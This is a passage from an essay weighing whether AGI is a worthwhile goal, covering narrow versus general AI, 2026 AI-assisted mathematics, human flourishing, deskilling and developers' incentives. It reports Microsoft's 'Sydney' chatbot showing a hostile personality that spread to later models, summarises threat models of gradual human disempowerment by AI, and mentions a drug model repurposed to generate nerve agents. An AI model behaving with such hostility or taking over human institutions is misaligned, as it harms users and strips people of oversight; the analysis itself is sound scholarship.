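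Blili-Hamelin and colleagues then consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. Morris and colleagues tried to do this with their levels, which separate disagreements about what AGI is from disagreements about its risks. Regulators could attach particular risks to each level, much as they do with levels of automated driving. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that such efforts will succeed, but they give three reasons for dropping the goal anyway.

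The first argument for aiming at specific benefits is that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having specific and varied goals. This will not persuade anyone who doesn't already think we should have such goals.

They also argue that "intelligence" and "generality" suggest so much that people will project utopias and disasters onto them however carefully researchers define them, and will use those visions to demand money and power. This is their best reason. Three years after Morris and colleagues published their levels, Huang could still announce that AGI had arrived without defining it. But a company could build the same system without calling it AGI, so the argument is stronger against the label than against the technology.

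Finally, they suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and almost every developer already claims to be pursuing it. They answer that people know how to test whether a technology helps patients or customers, and that democratic processes could settle disputes about what counts as a benefit. The first part of this answer works only for fairly narrow claims, such as whether a treatment for depression works, because researchers can't run a trial of "benefiting humanity".

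The case for measuring progress by particular abilities and benefits is convincing, but it leaves open whether a general system would be a good way to get them.

### The subtraction test

The online essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* asks whether people would lose anything if they had every ability they want from AGI, but in separate narrow models. It concludes that the usual arguments are really for some particular ability, such as adaptability, and invites readers to offer a better argument for generality.

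The result of the test depends on which abilities are on the list. If the list includes learning any new task as quickly as a capable person, then one of the "narrow" models is already general. If it doesn't, people lose any ability they forgot to list. The test does show that people value generality for what it does, which makes it reasonable to ask how much generality adds, but it can't show that generality is worthless.

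One answer is that a general system can apply ideas from one field to another. Darwin got part of his theory of natural selection from reading Malthus on human population. Separate biology and economics models would not make that connection unless somebody passed the idea from one to the other.

The essay compares a system that has 1,000 separate abilities with one that has only 100 but can extend them to slightly unfamiliar problems. If the second system could build on its own extensions, doubling the number of problems it could handle each round, it would overtake the first after four rounds, with 1,600. If it could only go one step beyond its training, it would stop at 200. Training on many things at once can also do damage, since a model may lose an old skill while learning a new one. People already carry ideas between narrow tools, so a general system adds only the connections that they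 would miss or find too slowly.

Another answer is that one general system would cost less than thousands of narrow ones. The essay replies that general models are very expensive to train and run, and suggests that the evidence so far may favor specialised ones, though it offers no measurements. The answer probably depends on how often people need each task. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to build and a narrow one costs $10 million. If they cost the same to run, the general model is cheaper for anyone with more than 100 tasks. But suppose the general model costs four cents more per answer:

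| Answers needed per task | Extra running cost per task | General model is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $0.4 million | 104 tasks |
| 100 million | $4 million | 167 tasks |
| 250 million | $10 million | Never |

These prices are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. A general model suits many tasks that each come up rarely, while a narrow one suits a task that people repeat constantly, such as reading chest X-rays. The sums also leave out any danger a general system creates for people who never bought it.

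The best answer is that nobody can list every future problem. When a new virus appears, no one has a model trained on it. A general system could start work immediately, whereas people would need time to gather data and build a narrow one. The essay objects that adaptability doesn't require generality, since bacteria are extremely adaptable but not general. But bacteria adapt because huge numbers die and a few mutants survive, which wouldn't work for a problem that people need to solve the first time. A better objection is that people are already general problem-solvers and can build narrow tools when they need them. The value of generality in AI then depends on how much time it would save and how much harm would occur in that time.

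Some supporters go further and call AGI the last invention people will need, because it would solve every other problem. The essay objects by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method is best for all possible problems. This objection is weak because the theorem averages over every logically possible problem, including those with no pattern to find, while real problems in physics and biology share a lot of structure. The essay is more persuasive when it points out that a brilliant problem-solver with the wrong goals could leave people worse off than several reliable narrow systems.

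### What narrow systems have achieved

AlphaFold is the standard example of AI aimed at a specific benefit. It predicts the shapes of proteins and cannot plan an experiment or write a letter. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its second version in a contest to predict proteins' shapes from their chemical sequences. Laboratories had worked out the shapes but had not yet published them, so the teams could not look up the answers. Independent assessors gave AlphaFold a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

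Other models built for a specific task have also produced useful results. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on about 2,300 molecules to predict which would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They used it to search about 6,000 known compounds and found one, halicin, that also worked against infections in mice. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, Lam and colleagues (2023) found that their model GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures they tested.

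In all three cases, people had already chosen the problem, and they had plenty of data and a clear way to score the answers. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that biologists had collected over about half a century. No comparable collection exists for depression or ageing, where it isn't clear what a model should predict. Narrow AI may therefore do much less for diseases that people understand least. Predicting a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a medicine.

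Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported changing a drug-design model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Limiting AI to one field removes some risks, such as those from a system that can do nearly every human job, but people could still misuse it within that field.

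### What general models did in 2026

In mathematics, general models have caught up with specialised ones. Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and they scored one point short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of its general model, Gemini, achieved a gold-medal score on that year's problems, working in ordinary language.

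In 2026 general models moved on to research. Anthropic reported in August that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but it raised the share of the points proven to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the paper. Scientific American reported that other mathematicians were impressed, though it considered the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

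In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already made significant progress on it, and that OpenAI prompted its model after hearing about their method. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. By 20 November mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, Gulf News reported in *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

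OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. The count depends on what is included. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, reports more than 350 findings, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. One was a proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told Roberts that it would have won a human an "instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Some of the other papers later needed correction or withdrawal, so the total is a poor guide to how many will last.

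On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach, working from a simpler problem he already understood, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

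The evidence that the proof is correct is now very strong. On 21 November, the non-profit that develops Lean and the organisation behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof after running several independent checkers (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement). A checker shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone also had to check that this statement was the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described before the proof existed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version.

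Other people at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortened version on 26 November, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also got favorable results from his own checks. Rubinstein's 265-page account for human readers still has gaps. In early December nobody fully understood the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication and two years of scrutiny.

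The proof is impressive evidence for general models, since Claude also writes emails and computer code and wasn't built just for number theory. It also supports the argument from transfer, at least within mathematics, because it combines ideas from several branches. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and didn't specify which one in his announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much special mathematical training it had. A person also set the direction. And people trust the result because of Lean's checker, which is very narrow software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the checker's rigid logic with the "fuzzy and statistical" working of modern AI models.

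It is much less clear that this ability will carry over to the benefits people want from AGI. The Riemann Hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner against building superintelligence, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test. Even if he is right, some benefits take far longer to test than mathematics. Volunteers certified 17 million lines of mathematics in a day, while a trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades. A model cannot learn from millions of attempts if each one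 takes that long to score.

A biological discovery would be better evidence, though it can be hard to tell how much a model contributed to it. Suppose a company announced that its model had found a new enzyme, and biologists who already worked on that enzyme replied that they had given the model their results. A laboratory could test whether the enzyme worked as described, but the test would not show how much the model had contributed.

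The record so far gives people good reason to want both narrow tools and general models, but less reason to want AGI in particular. A scientist can already ask a general model to write code, search the literature or build a narrow predictor, and then decide what to do with the results. Supporters of AGI need to show what it would add to this. The most plausible addition is speed, since AGI could do the scientist's part as well. Amodei's forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends on AGI doing that part.

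### Problems that more intelligence may not solve

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, questions whether even superintelligence would bring the benefits people expect. Its author argues that intelligence has many dimensions. Bats and chimpanzees, for example, have different mental abilities that suit their own lives, and it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale. It therefore isn't clear that more intelligence would be useful until someone specifies which abilities a problem requires.

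The author then poses a dilemma. A machine with every possible mental ability would need enormous computing power and might take too long to find an answer to climate change. A more limited machine could work in time, but its makers don't know in advance which ability will matter and might leave it out.

The chapter's best point is that climate change and poverty persist largely because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. Nobody knows whether there is a clever solution that everyone would accept and could afford. The author therefore rejects former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's proposal to build AI data centres as fast as possible. Schmidt's reasoning is that the world will miss its climate goals anyway.

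Supporters of AGI can answer that inventions often make cooperation easier. In the 1980s governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, partly because companies expected to have substitutes to sell. Cheap solar panels have also made it easier for countries to burn less coal. If a system invented a much cheaper source of clean power, no one would have to be persuaded to act against their interests. This is a strong reply, and it shows that a problem can be both a coordination problem and a technical one. But it does not establish that the inventor has to be an AGI, because narrow systems could pursue specific goals such as better batteries and solar cells.

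The chapter overstates its case in places. It concludes that, without good evidence, people must assume that superintelligence is much more likely to fail them than to help, but a lack of evidence supports uncertainty more than pessimism. It also suggests that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. That share is growing and is a real problem, but it is far from an extinction risk.

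### Whether general intelligence is good for a species

Klotz (2026) goes further in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* and doubts that general intelligence has been good even for humans. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have survived without general intelligence for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long. When an asteroid wiped out about 76% of species 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, able to eat many things and good at sheltering underground or in water. Nobody has found that clever animals did better in any of the mass extinctions.

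Larger brains can help individual animals but also make their species more fragile. Klotz cites Sol and colleagues (2007), who found that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), who found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly.

Klotz's central claim is that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. People have invented nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer pandemics, and he thinks this follows from intelligence itself, because the understanding that lets people cure a disease also lets them create one. If so, alignment would not remove the danger, because an AGI that did exactly what its users wanted would still give them new powers faster than they learned to control them. Klotz wants AGI's developers to bear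 the burden of proof, though he doesn't conclude that people should ban it.

But the comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. Today's crabs are not the same species as those of 450 million years ago, so Klotz is comparing one species with a whole lineage. Humans also belong to a lineage, the vertebrates, that has lasted about as long. A typical mammal species survives for roughly a million years, so humanity's 300,000 years is too short to count as a success or a failure. Klotz does acknowledge that his sample has survivorship bias, because the simple creatures that died out are not around to compare.

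Cyanobacteria are another of his bad examples of a safe strategy. More than two billion years ago, these microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. Some geologists think the oxygen also destroyed the greenhouse gases that kept the planet warm and helped to freeze most of its surface. The cyanobacteria survived, but without any intelligence they had changed their environment more than people have so far.

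The best reply to Klotz, as he recognises, is that only an intelligent species can foresee a catastrophe and prevent it. He answers that no species has yet done so, and that people seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to manage them. But there has been some progress. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The asteroid was far too small to threaten humanity, but no other species could have moved it. Still, asteroids that could wipe out humanity arrive many millions of years apart, while nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. On those numbers, the dangers that people create are more urgent.

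That leaves a reasonable warning about any technology that increases people's power faster than their ability to control it. The warning applies to AGI, but also to a narrow system for designing viruses, so it doesn't show that generality is the main problem. The evolutionary record also doesn't measure how good a life is while it lasts. Klotz accepts that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may be valuable even if they don't help a species survive, and some critics fear that AGI would damage those goods without killing anyone.

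## The argument that AGI would damage human flourishing

Philosophers use "flourishing" to mean a life that goes well as a whole, and most accounts of it include what people do as well as what they feel. A person can be free of pain, illness and poverty and still live badly. The dispute over AGI is mainly about four parts of flourishing: achieving something worthwhile, having skills, having close relationships, and having a say over one's life.

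The usual argument that good feelings are not enough comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do these things and not just feel as if they had. But they may refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, 46% said they would stay. The rest would have left for a real life they knew nothing about, which suggests that many people care about more than experience.

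If flourishing depends partly on what people do, even a perfectly safe AGI could damage it. For example, a village doctor who has spent thirty years learning to recognise illnesses might lose her patients to an AGI that is better at it. She could go on practising, but only on patients who would accept a worse diagnosis. Better alignment would not help her, because the AGI that replaced her already does exactly what her patients ask and nobody misuses it.

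One doctor's loss is clearly smaller than her patients' gain. The objection becomes serious only if nearly everyone suffers the same loss in nearly everything they are good at.

### Achievement

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful and that automation threatens it. Applied to AGI, the argument is roughly this:

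1. Achievement is an important part of a meaningful life.
2. People achieve something only if the result is valuable, takes effort and skill, and is to their credit.
3. AGI would do nearly all valuable intellectual work at least as well as people.
4. Therefore people would have far fewer chances to achieve anything valuable.

Danaher and Nyholm compare an "achievement gap" to a problem about blame. When an automated system hurts someone, there may be no person who is responsible. Likewise, when a system does something good, there may be no person who deserves the credit. A radiologist who approves a machine's finding can take less pride in it than one who spotted the tumour herself.

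Automation almost certainly creates some gaps of this kind. It is much less clear that people end up with fewer chances for achievement overall, because automation also removes drudgery and makes new projects possible. A biologist who cannot write software, for example, can have an AI write it for her and test an idea she would otherwise have had to drop. A net loss is more plausible with AGI than with earlier machines, since AGI could also do whatever new work people moved on to.

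Many jobs already offer little achievement. Danaher himself, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that work is bad for most people and that they should welcome its end. He hopes they would spend much of their time on games, broadly defined to include crafts and sports. Chess is still very popular decades after a computer beat the world champion, which supports his view. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019, saying that even the best player would face "an entity that cannot be defeated".

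But games are an easy case, because nobody outside the game needs the result. A cancer researcher wants there to be a cure. Once a machine has found one, she can't get the same satisfaction from finding it again herself.

*Deep Utopia* (2024), by Nick Bostrom, is the fullest reply to this worry, and it begins with a more severe version of the problem. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, most earlier utopias were "shallow". They still had scarcity and sickness, but people handled them better. Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which no human effort has any practical purpose. Compared with that, losing one's job is a fairly superficial problem. Someone who doesn't have to work can still go to the gym to get fit, but if tiny machines in her body kept her fit anyway, she would lose that reason to go. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI in such a society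 could do almost anything better than people could, including people's own personal enrichment.

Bostrom considers many sources of meaning that might survive. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several, such as honouring the traditions of one's elders, making the universe more interesting, and the "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs a particular person to do something. The last is the most promising. If a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice can't take his place. Keeping a promise, visiting a grandparent and performing many religious duties also require a particular person.

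This is enough only if being wanted can replace being needed. Purposes invented to keep busy can seem hollow, like hiding one's own keys to look for them. The wedding song is better because the bride cares who sings. But such tasks are a small part of most lives today, and it is hard to know whether they could fill a whole life. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a review that criticizes Bostrom's book for surveying possible answers without settling the question.

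Bostrom also expects human nature to become fully malleable, so people could presumably make themselves feel fulfilled by anything. That would prevent boredom, but anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has a similar reason to refuse to alter themselves this way.

His book shows that a life without useful work need not be empty, though something valuable could still be missing. The book also describes a world with superintelligence, whereas an AGI that only matched capable people would leave many practical reasons for effort in place.

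### Life without necessary work

In 1930 the textile factory that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal closed. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's *Marienthal* (1933) found that the villagers did less with their free time after losing their jobs, even though they had more of it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many of the men could hardly account for how they had spent the day.

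Later research suggests that unemployment does lasting damage. Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed about 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that those who lost their jobs were less satisfied with life even after finding new ones. But unemployed people also lose income and status while most of their neighbours still work, so this isn't good evidence about a world in which hardly anyone has to work.

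Retirement separates some of these effects. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, though they had not been working before either. People who retired from a job showed little change. Much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what society expects, and that misery might disappear if nobody expected people to work. Retirement is also an imperfect guide to life with AGI, because retired people usually chose to stop working and can look back on a career, which a 20-year-old in a world with AGI might never have.

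Most lottery winners keep working. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or about $1,100 for someone who won $100,000. This suggests that people don't give up work as soon as they can afford to do less of it. But most prizes were too small to live on for life, and employers still needed the winners.

Regular cash payments had similarly modest effects on work in trials. In an American trial that Vivalt and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560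 a month in 2017 and 2018. Those who answered a survey rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in a comparison group. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to reply.

These trials lasted only two or three years, and everybody knew they would end. They show that unconditional money doesn't make people idle or miserable, but they can't show what would happen if the economy no longer needed anyone's work.

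### What AI has done to jobs so far

Employment findings from 2026 are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory reported in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) that unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed jobs since late 2022, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

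Both results make sense if companies are keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. AI may not be the only reason, because higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic also affected industries exposed to AI, such as software. For now, AI has not made work unnecessary for most people. But if fewer beginners get jobs, fewer people will develop senior-level skills, and this could do harm long before AGI arrives.

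### Losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting companies. But the systems' dependence on human work and thought may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI replaced people throughout society, people could slowly lose their influence over these systems, even if no machine rebelled and no owner of AGI deliberately seized power.

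In the economy, people earn money by working, and companies make what people will spend it on. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Competition speeds this up, because a company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes people less useful even before it does.

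This could happen even while wages and incomes are rising. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from other economists, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. People could also get richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct 10%. If human-directed spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 15%, after 30 years people spend about 80% more than before but direct only about a fifth of the total. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

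Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it usually died out with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and exchange material could spread harmful ideas without that limit. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, and the posts entered later models' training data. Even another company's model could then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

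Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gave them a reason to educate their citizens and eventually let them vote, and it meant soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI supplied the tax revenue and the police, elections might continue, but governments could ignore the results with little consequence unless something else enforced them. AI might also draft laws so complicated that neither voters nor politicians could follow them.

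Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, only shifts the burden onto the state, because citizens who once supported their government would depend on it for their living.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil neglect their people because their revenue doesn't depend on the population. AGI could have the same effect in any country, and it could also replace officials and soldiers. Drago and Laine propose defences against AI disasters that don't require concentrating power, AI tools that make ordinary people more productive, and stronger democratic institutions.

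Political scientists disagree about how strong the resource curse is. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect in general. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

Alaska's experience is closer to what people would face if they lived on payments from AI. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the payment to about half of what residents had expected. They had no way to make him pay the rest, but two years later they elected a candidate who promised to restore the full payment. Payments have mostly stayed below the full amount since. Voting gave Alaskans some protection, but less than the promise of an income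 for life would suggest.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into powerlessness without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Serious conflict might even break out before AGI exists, because people expect it to arrive.

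He is right that the scenario leaves too little room for resistance. American politicians are already calling for a pause in AI development, and voters' opinions helped make new safety laws more likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and they argue that people's ability to resist would shrink as the economy depended less on them. If so, opposition is most likely to succeed early. The claim that the loss would be irreversible is harder to defend, since it assumes that nobody would act effectively during the many years a gradual process takes.

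Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If people were losing influence, these measures would help them notice while they could still do something about it.

### Losing skills

People get worse at what they stop practising. According to the deskilling argument, AI removes the need to practise, and skills are worth keeping both as a safeguard when machines fail and as part of a good life.

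*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) provides evidence of the first step. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlighted suspicious spots on the screen, but used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

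Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Corley and colleagues (2014) found that each one-point rise in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer. If lower detection caused the higher risk, a six-point fall would raise the risk by about 20%.

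But the study was observational, and other things changed over those six months. Counting the examinations with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although AI usually raises the detection rate in randomised trials. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the extra work lowered detection both with and without AI. It would also be surprising if 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies lost their skill in three months. They may have paid less attention because they had got used to waiting for the AI's highlights, and attention should be easier to recover than skill.

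Experiments with beginners are more convincing, and they show that the effect on learning depends on how the AI is designed. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), tested nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems, but then scored 17% worse than other students in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. AI can also improve people's skills. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo appeared, partly because they tried more new moves.

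An optimist could reply that losing a skill AGI has made redundant may not matter if AGI is always available, just as few people miss knowing how to shoe a horse. This argument works for many skills, but less well for those that people need to check the AI. A doctor who cannot find adenomas cannot tell when the system has missed one. The argument is weakest for judgement and clear thinking, which people use in almost everything they do, including deciding what to ask an AI for.

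### The Vatican's objection

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on AI and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, brings several of these concerns together. It mentions AGI by name, though most of its warnings apply to AI in general. The Catholic Church does not oppose technology as such. It regards science as a way for people to take part in God's work and hopes that AI will improve medicine and farming.

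The Vatican's main objection is to replacing people. It sees work as part of how people grow, express themselves and contribute to the lives of others, so it argues that "the goal should not be that technological progress increasingly replaces human work". It also warns that AI can deskill workers and make them keep pace with machines. It fears that human labour could lose its economic value, but insists that human lives have value regardless of what they produce. People who believe this need not feel worthless when a machine outperforms them, which answers part of the achievement argument.

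The note gives relationships equal weight. It argues that AI can only simulate empathy, because real empathy involves a whole person with a body and a life of their own. People who turn to a chatbot for companionship therefore risk replacing real relationships with an imitation. Kulveit and colleagues explain that many might do so anyway, because an AI can offer patience and affection that few human friends could match.

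The evidence on companionship is still thin. Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier at the end. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Pope Leo XIV has since made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on workers and industry. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, an achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and treats people as data.

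Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept much of this. The claim that people grow through useful work is partly empirical, and research on unemployment gives it some support. But a non-believer has less reason to accept that work has this role by its nature. If the role depends on custom, people might learn to grow in other ways.

### If everyone had an equal share

Some objections to AGI are about how people share the gains, and others are about AGI itself, or at least about using it for everything it can do. A useful test is to imagine that everyone owned an equal share of AGI's profits, which no government could take away. Only the second kind of objection would remain.

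Poverty from lost wages would disappear, and some of the distress of unemployment would too, especially if people no longer looked down on those without jobs. The achievement argument would hardly change, because having money would not stop researchers from becoming redundant, so it is the clearest objection to AGI itself. Deskilling would also continue, but better design and regular practice could reduce it, so it is mainly an objection to careless use.

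It is harder to say whether loss of influence is an objection to AGI itself or to how power would be shared. With equal ownership, people would still do most of the spending, and the state could not cut off their income. But owners could still leave their decisions to machines, and a government with automated police would still have less to fear from its citizens. Drago and Laine think strong institutions could deal with this, in which case the problem is largely how power is shared. Kulveit and colleagues are more doubtful, and wrote that no one had a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. If they are right, loss of influence is an objection to AGI itself.

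The benefits of AGI can outweigh even an objection to AGI itself. The people with the most achievement to lose are often scientists, doctors and writers who already live well, while those with the most to gain may be sick or poor. It would be hard to tell a parent whose child has malaria that a cure must wait so that researchers can have the satisfaction of finding it. The achievement argument is stronger where other people have little at stake. In those cases, people could keep some work for themselves, as athletes race on foot although cars are faster. They could do this on a large scale only if the companies that sell AGI and their customers were willing to leave some of its abilities unused.

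## Why developers may lack reasons to deploy AGI responsibly

Critics argue that the companies building AGI have too little reason to deploy it responsibly, even if the people who run them are decent. Responsible deployment means releasing and using a system only after reducing its risks to a justifiable level for everyone affected, not just its owner. A company would need a good reason to take precautions that require money or time, such as holding back some abilities of an AGI that it could sell to do nearly every job.

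### Three kinds of irresponsible deployment

A developer may release a system before it is safe. Its staff may have tested too little to notice the danger, or they may know about it and go ahead because a competitor is about to launch. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a system as responsibly developed only if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. By that standard, a company that skips its tests has acted irresponsibly even if its system causes no harm.

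A developer may also use a system, or let a customer use it, to benefit its owner at other people's expense. An AGI's owner could have it break into competitors' computers, exploit lonely people or help a president rig an election. The system might work perfectly while doing this. Better alignment would make the problem worse if it only made the system more obedient.

Finally, a product's social costs may fall on people other than its developer, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a company sells AI workers to a thousand employers, who dismiss their staff, and taxpayers then support the unemployed. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. Safeguards that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb don't prevent these costs, because they come from permitted uses that make money for the provider, as Aguirre argues in Keep The Future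 Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

More testing is a remedy for premature release, but it does little about the other two.

### Why a company might skip a worthwhile test

An example shows how a sensible company could make a choice that is terrible for everyone else. The figures are invented for illustration.

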